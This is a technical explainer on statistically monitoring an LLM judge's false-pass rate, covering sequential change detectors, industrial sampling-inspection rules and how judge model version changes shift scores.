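A monitor can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm and still recover from a quiet year if later bettors receive smaller stakes. For example, the bettor who joins at review τ could receive 1/(τ(τ + 1)) of a unit. These stakes sum to exactly 1 over an endless stream, so Ville's inequality applies to the bettors' combined wealth. But a bettor who joins after 15,600 reviews starts with about four billionths of a unit. The monitor would take eight or nine weeks to detect a tripled rate after one quiet year, and about eleven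 weeks after ten quiet years.

The delay therefore grows without limit, but only with the logarithm of the quiet period. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves that a detector with a fixed false-alarm probability over a whole monitoring period must have a delay that grows at least with the logarithm of that period's length. In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), the average delay is infinite when the probability of ever raising a false alarm is bounded, so the paper gives delays that hold with high probability instead.

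For a permanent monitor, it is usually better to limit how often false alarms occur than to limit the chance of ever raising one. The operator spends some time investigating a false alarm, and monitoring then continues. A limit on the chance of a first false alarm doesn't cover later ones unless the operator reserves part of the 5% for them. That kind of limit suits a monitor with an end date, such as a three-month trial of a new judge, or one whose alarm would trigger something hard to undo.

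A middle course is to limit the probability of a false alarm over a fixed period. If the operator raises its CUSUM threshold from 5.45 to about 6.9, that probability drops from about 20% to 5% for the first year. The average time to detect a tripled rate rises only from 2.5 weeks to 3.2.

The average run length doesn't control when false alarms happen. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of a rule that flips a coin and raises an alarm at either the first observation or the seventh. Its average run length is four, but half the time it gives a false alarm immediately. Ramdas proves that e-detectors can't do this, because with a threshold of *b*, the probability of a false alarm within *t* observations is at most *t*/*b*. For the operator's threshold of 70,200, that is at most 22% in the first year.

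Ruling out early alarms delays detection if the judge is already bad at the start. Ramdas compares rules that have an average run length of 100, using a shift of one standard deviation that is present from the first observation. A chart that accepts a 10% false-alarm risk on the first observation detects the shift immediately 39% of the time, while no e-detector rule can do so more than 9% of the time. That chart's worst-case average delay is slightly longer, at 11.5 observations compared with 10.8. CUSUM's head start involves the same trade-off.

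### PITMonitor

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses the shrinking-stakes method to monitor *calibration*, or how well a model's predicted probabilities match what happens. Its PITMonitor is for models that predict a whole distribution instead of a single value. For each outcome, it computes the *probability integral transform*, the share of the predicted distribution at or below the actual result, and ranks this value among all earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The bettor wins by noticing that new values keep landing at similar ranks.

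PITMonitor needs no baseline period, and consistent miscalibration does not trigger its alarm. It does signal when calibration improves, so someone has to check whether calibration got better or worse. The operator would need the judge's probability of a violation for each answer, along with the reviewer's verdict, so the method can't be used with a judge that outputs only pass or fail.

Farran tested it on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 items before a change and 2,500 after, and compared it with seven drift detectors from the river software library at their default settings. The change was abrupt, gradual, or limited at first to part of the inputs before spreading. The table includes HDDM-A, a relative of DDM that uses a bound on how far an average can deviate by chance.

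| Detector | False alarm before the change | Change detected (abrupt / gradual / expanding) | Mean delay in items (abrupt / gradual / expanding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96% / 96% / 96% | 77 / 189 / 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99% / 99% / 99% | 27 / 27 / 115 |
| HDDM-A | 6.0% | 94% / 94% / 53% | 60 / 168 / 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 91% / 90% / 22% | 405 / 666 / 2,050 |

PITMonitor's false alarm rate stayed within its guaranteed limit of 5%, and it missed a change only in streams where it had already raised a false alarm. But ADWIN did better on every measure and detected the expanding change about seventeen times as fast. The other four detectors gave false alarms in at least 90% of streams. This is a reason to distrust their default settings more than the methods, because a user could raise the thresholds.

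Farran objects that ADWIN limits false alarms only within a single window, so they can accumulate over a long stream. The argument is sound, but a stable period of 2,500 items is too short to show the effect. A longer period would also be harder for PITMonitor, and Farran warns that it may then fail to detect a change. Its betting pattern adapts more slowly after a long history, and new values look less unusual as more of them join the ranking, so the signal fades. The ADWIN comparison also doesn't carry over directly to an operator with rare false passes, because ADWIN received the size of the model's error on every item.

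### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

The operator has only 300 human labels a week but can run a second model on thousands of answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. At each step, its method uses the human labels to correct the second model's results, a technique called prediction-powered inference. It then calculates a lower bound, valid at all times simultaneously, on the average error rate since deployment. The monitor signals when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance. The guarantee doesn't depend on the second model's accuracy.

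This method extends supervised risk monitoring, which uses only labelled items, from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). That paper argues that a monitor should ignore changes in the data that don't make the model noticeably worse.

Zhang and colleagues used one labelled and fifteen unlabelled items per step, and generally allowed a 25% probability of ever raising a false alarm, which is far more lenient than 5%. In one test, they gave Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, harder questions from step 200, and its average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and a version that used only the labelled items did so at about step 530. In another test, on images with increasing noise, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labelled-only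 version at about step 800, while a monitor without labels never raised one.

The gain depends on the second model. With GPT-4.1 supplying the extra labels, the alarm on the question-answering task came at step 450 on average, compared with step 509 for the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. If the weight on the second model's labels is fixed, a poor model can make the monitor slower than it would be with human labels alone. When the monitor learned the weight from past data, it did about as well as with human labels alone. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) reports a larger gain on a single data stream, where a detector using model predictions found a change that the detector using only labels missed.

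Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their monitor with CUSUM, ADWIN or any other classical detector. For rare failures, a CUSUM or a likelihood-ratio bet would probably be faster. By their approximation, the labelled-only monitor would need about 1,270 reviews to confirm that a true rate of 1.5% is above 0.5%, at a 5% false-alarm risk and with no extra tolerance. The likelihood-ratio bet needs about 460. Even a second model that always agreed with the reviewers, run on fifteen extra answers per review, would reduce the 1,270 only to about 900. The corrected results can fall below 0 or above 1, and the bound has to allow for that wider range.

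The monitor also averages over the whole period since deployment, so a year without change delays its alarms too. If the operator sets the limit at its 1% tolerance and the rate rises from 0.5% to 1.5% after a year, the average doesn't exceed 1% until a second year has passed. In the question-answering test, the change came after only 200 steps. To catch later changes, an operator would have to restart the averaging at intervals and divide the false-alarm allowance among the restarts.

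## Rules for checking less and for returning to full checking

An operator whose judge has a good record will want to do fewer than 300 human reviews a week. Under *reduced checking*, the operator lowers the rate of reference checks after good results and restores the full rate after bad ones.

### Pooling stable weeks

One week of reviews is rarely enough to justify reducing them, since even a judge with a 0.5% false-pass rate produces the required sample with no false passes in only 22% of weeks. If a control chart shows no sign of change, the operator can treat several weeks as samples from the same process and pool them. Finding at most six false passes among 1,200 passed answers over four weeks rules out a 1% rate at 95% confidence. A judge with a 0.5% rate meets this standard about 61% of the time, and one with a 0.25% rate about 97% of the time.

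Stability alone does not justify checking less. A judge with a steady false-pass rate of 1.2% could stay in control indefinitely but would meet the pooled standard only about 1% of the time.

The pooled count can miss a recent change. If the rate is 0.5% for three weeks and 1.5% in the fourth, the total is still six or fewer about 21% of the time. The chart helps with changes that are several weeks old but adds little for the latest week, because a week bad enough to trigger a signal would almost always push the total above six. Repeated attempts are another risk, since a judge with a 1% rate has a 45% chance of qualifying at least once in a year of thirteen separate four-week blocks. The operator therefore needs a good rule for withdrawing reduced checking as well as one for granting it.

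Reduced checking also delays the chart's signal to return to full checking. If the operator drops to 120 reviews a week and keeps its CUSUM tuned to 1.5%, detecting a tripled false-pass rate takes a little over six weeks on average instead of two and a half. The extra violations that reach users in that time rise from about 1,200 to about 3,000. False alarms also become rarer, so the operator could lower the threshold to make detection somewhat faster.

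### Normal, tightened and reduced inspection

Factories have long used fixed rules to decide how strictly to inspect. Under the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), known as MIL-STD-105E, inspection starts at *normal*, moves to *tightened* when too many lots fail, and may move to *reduced* after a run of good lots. The department cancelled the standard in 1995, but ISO 2859-1, which descends from it, has the same three regimes. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the ISO rules without naming an edition.

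| Switch | MIL-STD-105E | ISO 2859-1, as charted by SQC Online |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive lots rejected | The same |
| Tightened to normal | 5 consecutive lots accepted | The same |
| Normal to reduced | Last 10 lots accepted, total defectives within a limit, steady production, and reduced inspection considered desirable | Switching score of at least 30 |
| Reduced to normal | 1 lot rejected, a sample result between the acceptance and rejection numbers, irregular or delayed production, or other conditions that warrant it | 1 lot rejected |
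| Stop accepting on samples | 5 lots rejected while on tightened inspection | The same |

The *switching score* is a running total of points for good lots. In the 1999 edition of the ISO standard, under a plan that allowed two or more failures, each lot that would also have passed the next stricter plan added three points, and any other result reset the score to zero. The fastest way to reach 30 was therefore ten such lots in a row.

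Suppose the operator treats each week as a lot. It accepts a week with up to three false passes in 300 reviews under normal inspection, or up to two under tightened inspection.

| True false-pass rate | Chance that ten given weeks are all accepted | Average weeks from normal to tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 51% | 80 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 6.3 |
| 2% | Almost zero | 2.3 |

Once on tightened inspection, a judge with a 0.5% rate returns to normal about 88% of the time, while a judge with a 1% rate has five weeks rejected, and so loses sample-based acceptance, about 93% of the time. The rules protect users over a series of lots even though the normal plan accepts a judge with a 1% rate in 65% of individual weeks. This protection is slow. If a judge's rate doubled to 1%, the operator would take about six weeks to reach tightened inspection and usually another eight or nine to end sample-based acceptance.

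The CUSUM tuned to 1% detects a doubling about as fast as the two-in-five rule, but averages 234 weeks between false alarms instead of 80. An operator that already runs a CUSUM can therefore use its alarm to end reduced checking. Requiring ten separate acceptances also makes poor use of 3,000 reviews. If the operator pooled the reviews and allowed 20 false passes in total, it would accept a judge with a 0.5% false-pass rate about 92% of the time, and one with a 1% rate about 3.5% of the time.

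Returning to a lower rate should require more than a run of good weeks. *MIL-STD-1916*, a later US military standard, allows a return from tightened to normal inspection only if five consecutive lots pass and the supplier has corrected the cause of the failures. Similarly, the operator should find out why the judge let violations through before cutting the reviews again. The operator could also replace the fixed steps with a sampling rate that rises as evidence of a change accumulates.

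### Skipping whole batches

A *skip-lot* plan reduces checking by accepting some lots without inspecting them. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the third edition of ISO 2859-1, adds a procedure for moving to skip-lot inspection from either normal or reduced inspection. The final draft, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), requires the ten preceding lots to meet stated criteria. Inspectors then check two lots in every five, chosen at random so that a supplier can't predict which lots they will skip and send its worst ones then.

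Besides good samples, the procedure requires high-quality products and a producer with a satisfactory quality assurance system and effective controls. BSI's *What is BS ISO 2859-1* lists new requirements for qualifying both producers and products. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, notes that "supplier" in the revised switching table includes internal suppliers who release products from one process to another, which describes a company's own judging team fairly well. Vandenbemden, a member of a US standards committee, also wrote in April that ISO's editors had introduced errors into the approved draft, so users of the new edition should look for corrections.

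For this operator, reviewing 300 answers in each of two weeks out of five takes the same average effort as reviewing 120 every week. Suppose the operator returns to normal checking after four false passes in a sample of 300, or after three in a sample of 120.

| What happens | 300 reviews in 2 weeks out of 5 | 120 reviews every week |
|---|---|---|
| Rate stays at 0.5% | False return every 38 weeks | False return every 44 weeks |
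| Rate doubles to 1% | Return after 7.1 weeks | Return after 8.4 weeks |
| Rate triples to 1.5% | Return after 3.8 weeks | Return after 3.7 weeks |
| Rate is 5% for one week only | 40% chance of detection | 94% chance of detection |

The two schemes detect lasting changes about equally well, but skipping weeks misses most short faults. Skip-lot plans make sense in a factory if each inspection has a large set-up cost, such as travel to a distant site. Human review of chatbot answers has little set-up cost, so this operator should usually take a smaller sample every week.

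### Dodge's continuous plan

In 1943, Harold Dodge published a plan that doesn't need lots. His paper, *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, introduced what engineers now call *CSP-1*. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), from Bell Laboratories, describes its steps, which for passed answers are:

1. Review every answer in order until *i* in a row are acceptable. Dodge's successors call *i* the *clearing number*.
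2. Then review only a fraction *f* of the answers.
3. When a reviewer finds a false pass, return to step 1.

Let *p* be the false-pass rate and *q* = 1 − *p*, and suppose false passes occur independently. The average number of answers that reviewers must read to find *i* acceptable ones in a row is

u = (1 − qⁱ) ÷ (p·qⁱ)

During sampling, reviewers read 1/*p* answers on average before they find a false pass. They read only a fraction *f* of the stream, so during that time v = 1/(*f p*) answers go by. Over a whole cycle, reviewers read u + 1/p answers, which simplifies to 1/(p·qⁱ), out of a total of u + v. Dividing the first by the second gives the *average fraction inspected*:

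F = f ÷ (f + (1 − f)·qⁱ)

The *average outgoing quality* is the long-run share of bad items left after checking. If the operator replaces every false pass that reviewers find with an acceptable answer, only the unreviewed answers can still contain violations, so

average outgoing quality = p·(1 − F)

This quantity is small when the judge is very good, because the judge makes few false passes. It is also small when the judge is very bad, because reviewers then read nearly everything. Its maximum, called the *average outgoing quality limit*, lies between these extremes.

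With *i* = 300 and *f* = 0.6%, the limit is almost exactly the operator's 1% tolerance.

| True false-pass rate | Share of passed answers reviewed | Reviews a week | Outgoing false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 380 | 0.10% |
| 0.5% | 2.6% | 1,260 | 0.49% |
| 1% | 11% | 5,200 | 0.89% |
| 1.32% (worst point) | 25% | 11,700 | 1.00% |
| 2% | 72% | 34,300 | 0.56% |

The sampling phase requires 285 reviews a week (0.6% of 47,500), which is within the reviewers' capacity of 300. But even at the judge's usual 0.5% rate, reviewers find a false pass after about five days of sampling. They then have to read about 700 answers on average before sampling can resume, which takes more than two weeks at that capacity. At the worst point, almost a quarter of all passed answers need a review. If the operator can't provide those reviews and keeps sampling instead, the outgoing rate is practically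 the same as the incoming rate, and the plan no longer limits it to 1%.

The guarantee also depends on holding answers back until the checks are complete. If a chatbot replies immediately, the user has already seen a violation by the time a check finds it. CSP-1 can still determine how much of such a system's output to review, but its guaranteed outgoing violation rate applies only if the operator can delay or withdraw answers.

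A lot-by-lot plan also has an average outgoing quality if the operator checks rejected batches in full and replaces the failures. ISO approximates it as the incoming failure rate times the probability of acceptance. For the plan that accepts a batch after 299 clean reviews, the average outgoing failure rate never exceeds about 0.12%. This limit is far stricter than the operator needs, and the plan would require about 30,000 reviews a week at the incoming failure rate where the outgoing rate is highest.

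A stronger model could do the full checking when people can't. At the price Li reports for a strong judge, 11,700 checks would cost about $18. However, the calculation assumes that the checker catches every false pass. If a strong model did all the checking and caught only 80% of them, the outgoing rate could reach about 1.3% as the judge got moderately worse. If the judge got much worse still, the rate would rise again with no fixed limit, because even full checking would miss a fifth of the false passes.

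Factories have the same problem with tired or careless inspectors. ASTM, a standards organisation, includes *checking inspection* in its continuous sampling standard. To measure the screening crew's effectiveness, the supplier samples, at a rate of *f* or higher, items the crew has already inspected in full. The operator can do the same by having people review a random sample of the answers the stronger model has cleared.

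Dodge's calculation assumes that the false-pass rate stays constant. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959) derived the outgoing limit for CSP-1 without that assumption, and their limit can be much higher. Suppose a judge made no mistakes during full checking and then passed only violations during sampling. Each cycle would contain 300 good answers followed by an average of 167 violations, of which reviewers would catch only the last, so about 35% of all answers would be undetected violations. Ordinary drift won't follow the review schedule this closely, but an attacker who could tell when full checking had ended might match this pattern more closely. The operator should therefore keep its current review rate secret from users.

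### The case against sampling inspection

Some statisticians have argued that sampling batches from a stable process is pointless. The mathematical argument comes from Alexander Mood's *On the Dependence of Sampling Inspection Plans Upon Population Distributions* (1943). If every answer has the same known probability of being a false pass, independently of the others, the number of false passes in the sample is independent of the number in the rest of the batch.

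The theorem holds because the sample and the remainder consist of different answers, and the result for one answer has no effect on the others. If the rate is known to be 0.5%, the operator should expect 236 false passes among the 47,200 unreviewed answers whether its reviewers found none in their 300 or five. Rejecting the week because they found five would therefore be a reaction to chance.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming added an argument from costs. Suppose a fraction *p* of items are bad, a review costs *k*₁, and a bad item that gets through costs *k*₂. Reviewing an item then saves *p*·*k*₂ on average, so the cheapest policy is to review nothing if *p* is less than *k*₁/*k*₂ and everything if *p* is greater. For a stable process with a known *p*, partial sampling is never cheaper than the better of these two policies, and it is normally more expensive.

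Suppose a review costs this operator $2 and a violation that reaches a user costs $200, so the break-even rate is 1%. The table gives the weekly cost of each policy at the judge's usual rate of 0.5%.

| Policy | Cost of reviews | Cost of violations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | $47,500 | $47,500 |
| Review 300 | $600 | $47,200 | $47,800 |
| Review everything | $95,000 | $0 | $95,000 |

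By Deming's rule, the 300 reviews lose $300 a week.

Both arguments are correct under their assumptions, but they assume that the operator already knows the rate and that it won't change. If the rate varies from batch to batch with variance τ², the covariance between the number of failures in a sample of *n* and the number in the rest of a batch of *N* is

n·(N − n)·τ²

The number of false passes in a sample helps predict the number in the unchecked remainder, unless the false-pass rate never varies. Suppose the rate is 0.5% in nine weeks out of ten and 2% in the other. After a sample with no false passes, the operator should expect about 237 in the remainder. After a sample with five, the operator should expect about 630, because there is a 56% chance that this is a 2% week.

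Hald (1978) explains in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes* that the designers of the classical plans added their restrictions to protect against outliers. The plans are therefore most useful when most batches come from a stable process and an occasional one doesn't. The sample can help identify the exceptional batch even though it gives no information about differences among the ordinary ones.

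The same reply applies to a judge that changes permanently. The weekly sample tests whether the false-pass rate has changed since the operator decided to rely on the judge. Its net cost is $300 a week, or $15,600 a year. A tripled false-pass rate adds 475 violations a week, or $95,000 in damage, so detecting and correcting one such change a week earlier would pay for about six years of sampling. Deming's rule leaves out this benefit because it takes the rate as given.

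Mood's theorem implies that a count slightly above average from a stable judge is a poor reason to reread the whole week, and a clean week is poor evidence that the week was better than usual. The operator will get more from the reviews by adding them to a CUSUM and acting when the accumulated evidence points to a change. It should also base the number of reviews on how quickly it needs to detect a change, rather than on the size of the batch.

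### Events that end reduced checking

Some changes should end reduced checking even if reviewers have found no extra false passes. The Department of Defense requires a return to normal inspection when production becomes irregular or delayed, or when other conditions warrant it. ISO intends its rules for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process, and requires users to treat different processes separately. A judge with a new model or prompt is a new process for this purpose, and the old judge's good results show very little about the new judge's false-pass rate.

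For a judged pipeline, the operator should return to at least the normal rate of reviews when any of these happens:

- The judge runs on a new model version, or the operator changes its prompt, examples, settings or pass threshold.
- The chatbot gets a new model, prompt or set of tools, which can raise the false-pass rate even when the judge is unchanged.
- A new kind of input arrives, such as another language, a new group of customers or a subject that the earlier samples hardly covered.
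- The policy or the reviewers' instructions change, so that the old human labels reflect a different standard.
- Reviews stop being a random sample of passed answers, for instance because a backlog makes reviewers skip the long ones.
- The control chart signals, or the judge's share of flagged answers changes sharply without an explanation.

The operator knows about most of these on the day they happen, whereas at 120 reviews a week its CUSUM needs about six weeks to detect even a tripled rate. Returning to 300 a week until the new judge has its own clean four-week record requires at least 720 extra reviews. That is reasonable for a new model version but may be excessive for a corrected spelling mistake in the prompt. The operator could decide in advance which edits are small enough to exempt, but it should base that decision on a test of whether the judge's verdicts change, because a small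 change in wording can have a large effect on a language model.

Frequent changes to the judge also limit how much an operator can reduce checking. If a team edits the judge's prompt every three weeks, no version accumulates the four weeks of results needed to qualify for reduced checking. The team can either group its edits into fewer releases or keep reviewing at the normal rate.

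## How judges change and what the change looks like

When the false-pass rate rises, an operator needs to know why, because fixing the chatbot won't help if the judge has changed. *Drift*, any change over time in the quantities a pipeline measures, can come from three sources.

| Source | What has changed | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge change | The judge scores the same items differently | The provider replaces the model behind the judge | Return to the old version or adjust for the new one |
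| System change | The quality of the judged system's outputs | A new chatbot prompt doubles the number of violations | Repair the chatbot |
| Loss of fit | The items or the standard, so that an unchanged judge agrees less with the reference check | Customers start asking about medication, or the policy becomes stricter | Revise the judge's instructions |

Published work uses "judge drift" for both judge change and loss of fit. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses it for loss of fit, and its definition doesn't require the judge to change. The difference matters because keeping the judge on a fixed version guards against judge change but not against loss of fit.

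### The noise floor of an unchanged judge

Even an unchanged judge can give the same item different verdicts on different runs, partly because language models are normally set to choose each word at random from the likely candidates. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

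The usual explanation for the remaining variation is that a provider's servers process many users' requests together. The mix of requests slightly alters the rounding in the model's arithmetic, which can change the verdict when two verdicts are almost equally likely.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judges compare pairs of answers ten times each at temperature 0, with the model version fixed. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts from run to run. The rate was about 40% among comparisons where its verdict ever changed, so roughly one comparison in eight accounted for all the changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Gemini picked the same top models in every run, but the top three or top five picked by each of the two Sonnet judges differed in about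 half of all pairs of runs.

Near-ties are common when a judge compares two good answers. A judge that checks for policy violations would presumably give inconsistent verdicts less often, because most chatbot answers are clearly acceptable.

A control chart already allows for this variation if it is steady, because the baseline weeks contain it too. It is more of a problem when an operator compares two judge versions item by item, since some verdicts would differ even if the versions were identical. The operator should run each version twice on the same items. The disagreement between a version's own two runs is the *noise floor*, and only disagreement between versions that exceeds it is evidence of a judge change.

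### Unannounced changes behind an API

Operators usually reach a commercial model by sending requests from their software to an API. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 *endpoints*, each one model at one provider, for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x", asked for a single word fragment, and recorded the probabilities the model gave the most likely replies. They reported a change only when the difference between two successive days was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms.

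The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. It found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but it observed those for only 6.9 years in total. As in a zero-failure sampling plan, that rules out only rates above about 0.43 per endpoint per year at 95% confidence.

Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, and none confirmed one. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

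Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, tested a method that needs only the model's output. They searched for prompts on which a model alternates between two replies at temperature 0, because even a tiny change to the model tends to make it give only one of them. Eight of 53 endpoints changed persistently within 23 days. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The results imply about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier work, although the period was short and most of the endpoints were cheap. The paper also cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

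Both methods can often detect a single step of extra training, which would rarely change a judge's verdicts. They also can't tell a new model from new server software. An alarm from either method is therefore a reason to rescore stored items, not evidence that the verdicts have changed.

Interest in the subject goes back to a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found substantial changes in ChatGPT's behaviour over a few months. They compared versions that were openly different, so their results aren't evidence of unannounced changes.

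### What a new version does to the scores

Announced upgrades also change scores, often by a lot. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used twelve judges to mark student essays, including 977 Brazilian ones on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and compared five pairs of older and newer models. All five changes made the judge stricter or more lenient, by up to 133 points. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which strictness changes but agreement doesn't. A provider withdrew one of the twelve judges during the study, so an operator can't count on keeping a fixed version indefinitely.

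The change of judge alone made the average score appear to fall by 133 points. Adjusting the new scores with a sample of human-marked essays reduced that fall to 0.1 points, but it didn't remove the judges' disagreements about individual essays.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, explain why one kind of adjustment can't repair every change. They describe a judge's score for an item *x* as

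s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of the item on each criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and *w* is the weight on each criterion. The offset *b* makes the judge generally stricter or more lenient, and *g* is an increasing function that turns the total into a score. A new version of the judge can change *w*, *b* or *g*, which gives three classes of failure.

| Class | What changes | Signature | Remedy |
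|---|---|---|---|
| Moved origin | The offset *b* | Scores shift but items keep their order | Calibrate, by converting old scores to the new scale |
| Changed order | The weights *w* | Pairs of items swap places | Rescore the old items with the new judge |
| Lost resolution | The function *g* becomes nearly flat | Most items get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

Calibration can't correct a change in how the judge ranks items, because two items with the same old score may now deserve different new ones. It also can't restore lost resolution, because the new scores no longer contain the information needed to tell some items apart.

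Zhang and Yang tested three upgrades of open-weight judges on 348 machine-learning research proposals, for which they had human reviewers' scores and verified lists of flaws. Forty-eight proposals served as *anchors*, a fixed set that every judge scores. They chose 12 anchors for being sound and 12 for being flawed, and the other 24 were ordinary. The remaining 300 proposals formed the pool. They fixed every model's weights and used the same prompts and proposals for both versions of each judge, so any difference in scores had to come from the new version or from run-to-run noise. They also registered their analysis before generating each stage's scores.

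Shifts in the table are in units of the scores' standard deviation. *Separation* is the gap between the scores of sound and flawed anchors, relative to the spread within each group. The rank correlation, Kendall's τ, is 1 if both versions rank the proposals identically and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
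| Shift on the pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Separation | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |
| Rank correlation on the pool | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Tied pairs in the pool | 18% | 26% | 86% |
| Top 30% replaced | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Main failure | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |

Qwen clearly became more lenient, and Gemma's small shift towards strictness on the pool could be chance. These results contradict the common assumption that newer judges are stricter.

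Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, and its lists of defects separated sound anchors from flawed ones better than the old version's did. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores. On 48 pieces of code, the same version was much more lenient than its predecessor, but its scores didn't collapse to a single value. The failure was therefore specific to one combination of model, prompt and subject, and an operator couldn't have predicted it from tests on another subject.

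Zhang and Yang also tested whether the gaps arose because the new version knew more about the proposals. Giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal barely changed the gaps, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. But the facts covered only about 5% of the flaws reviewers had identified, so better evidence might have narrowed the gaps more.

Some of the reordering was noise. When Zhang and Yang ran each judge over the pool a second time, 24% of the items in Qwen 3.5's top 30% changed, and 38% in Mistral 3.1's. Turnover between versions exceeded the average turnover from rerunning each version by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

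For Mistral, that implies a total turnover of about 34% instead of the 59% in the main analysis. The difference probably comes from ties. If 93% of proposals have the same score, the top 30% depends mostly on how the software breaks ties, and choosing proposals at random would replace 70% of the old selection. The 59% shows that the ranking no longer separated most proposals, but it is a poor measure of how many assessments changed.

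### Why a chart of the mean is not enough

Suppose the old version of a judge gives soundness 70% of the weight and novelty 30%, and the new version reverses those weights. One proposal rates 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another rates 4 and 8. The first proposal's score falls from 6.8 to 5.2, and the second's rises from 5.2 to 6.8. The proposals have swapped places, but the mean is still 6.0 and the spread is the same, so no chart of the scores alone can detect the swap. To detect it, the operator has to score the same items with both versions and compare the results item by item.

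The new version of Gemma, for example, was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the mean shifted by 0.11. The new ranking of the proposals was also better. Its correlation with the reviewers' soundness scores was 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A changed ranking can therefore be a reason to adopt the new judge and rescore the old items.

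Lost resolution does move the mean, but an operator relying on the chart could choose the wrong remedy. Mistral's shift looks like ordinary leniency, which an operator might correct by subtracting a constant, but 93% of the proposals would still be tied. If the operator then recalculated the chart's limits from the new scores, the chart would look unusually stable. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score barely responds when the quality of the items falls. The share of items with the most common score, the share of tied pairs and the standard deviation all reveal the lost resolution, and none of them needs human labels.

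The same failures can affect a pass-or-fail judge. In the running example, the judge flags 2,500 answers a week, of which 1,500 are violations. Suppose a new version flagged 1,000 violations and 1,500 acceptable answers. The number of flags would be the same, so a chart of the share of flagged answers would not show the change, but the false-pass rate would triple from 0.5% to about 1.6%.

### An audit before the switch

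Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on the anchors before a new version goes into use. The operator asks three questions in order.

| Question | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half of scores on one value, or separation below 0.30 | Don't deploy it |
| Has the order changed? | Rank correlation between versions below each version's correlation with itself on a second run | Rescore, or keep the old judge |
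| Has the origin moved? | More than 10% of items cross the acceptance mark | Calibrate on the anchors |

Zhang and Yang wrote down the thresholds after seeing much of the data, so success on the original three pairs is only a demonstration. The later test on two API pairs is better evidence. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, with good separation, and 12.5% of anchors crossed the acceptance mark. Under the rule, the recommended response was calibration. On 220 proposals from the pool, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% crossed the mark, so the diagnosis held, but the change was larger than it had been on the anchors. Calibration reduced the share crossing the mark from 33% to 19%. In the other pair, DeepSeek's larger model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its smaller one. The recommended response was again calibration, but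 Zhang and Yang didn't check that result on the pool.

The GPT verdict was close. Only six of the 48 anchors had crossed the mark, and the rule needed five.

The rule that Zhang and Yang fixed in advance also had no threshold for rank correlation, only for separation and for crossing the acceptance mark. The GPT pair would have failed the published threshold for rank order, because the two versions correlated at 0.85, while each correlated with itself at 0.89 or 0.92. The audit would then have recommended rescoring instead of calibration. Qwen would have failed in the same way, although the paper treats it mainly as a moved origin.

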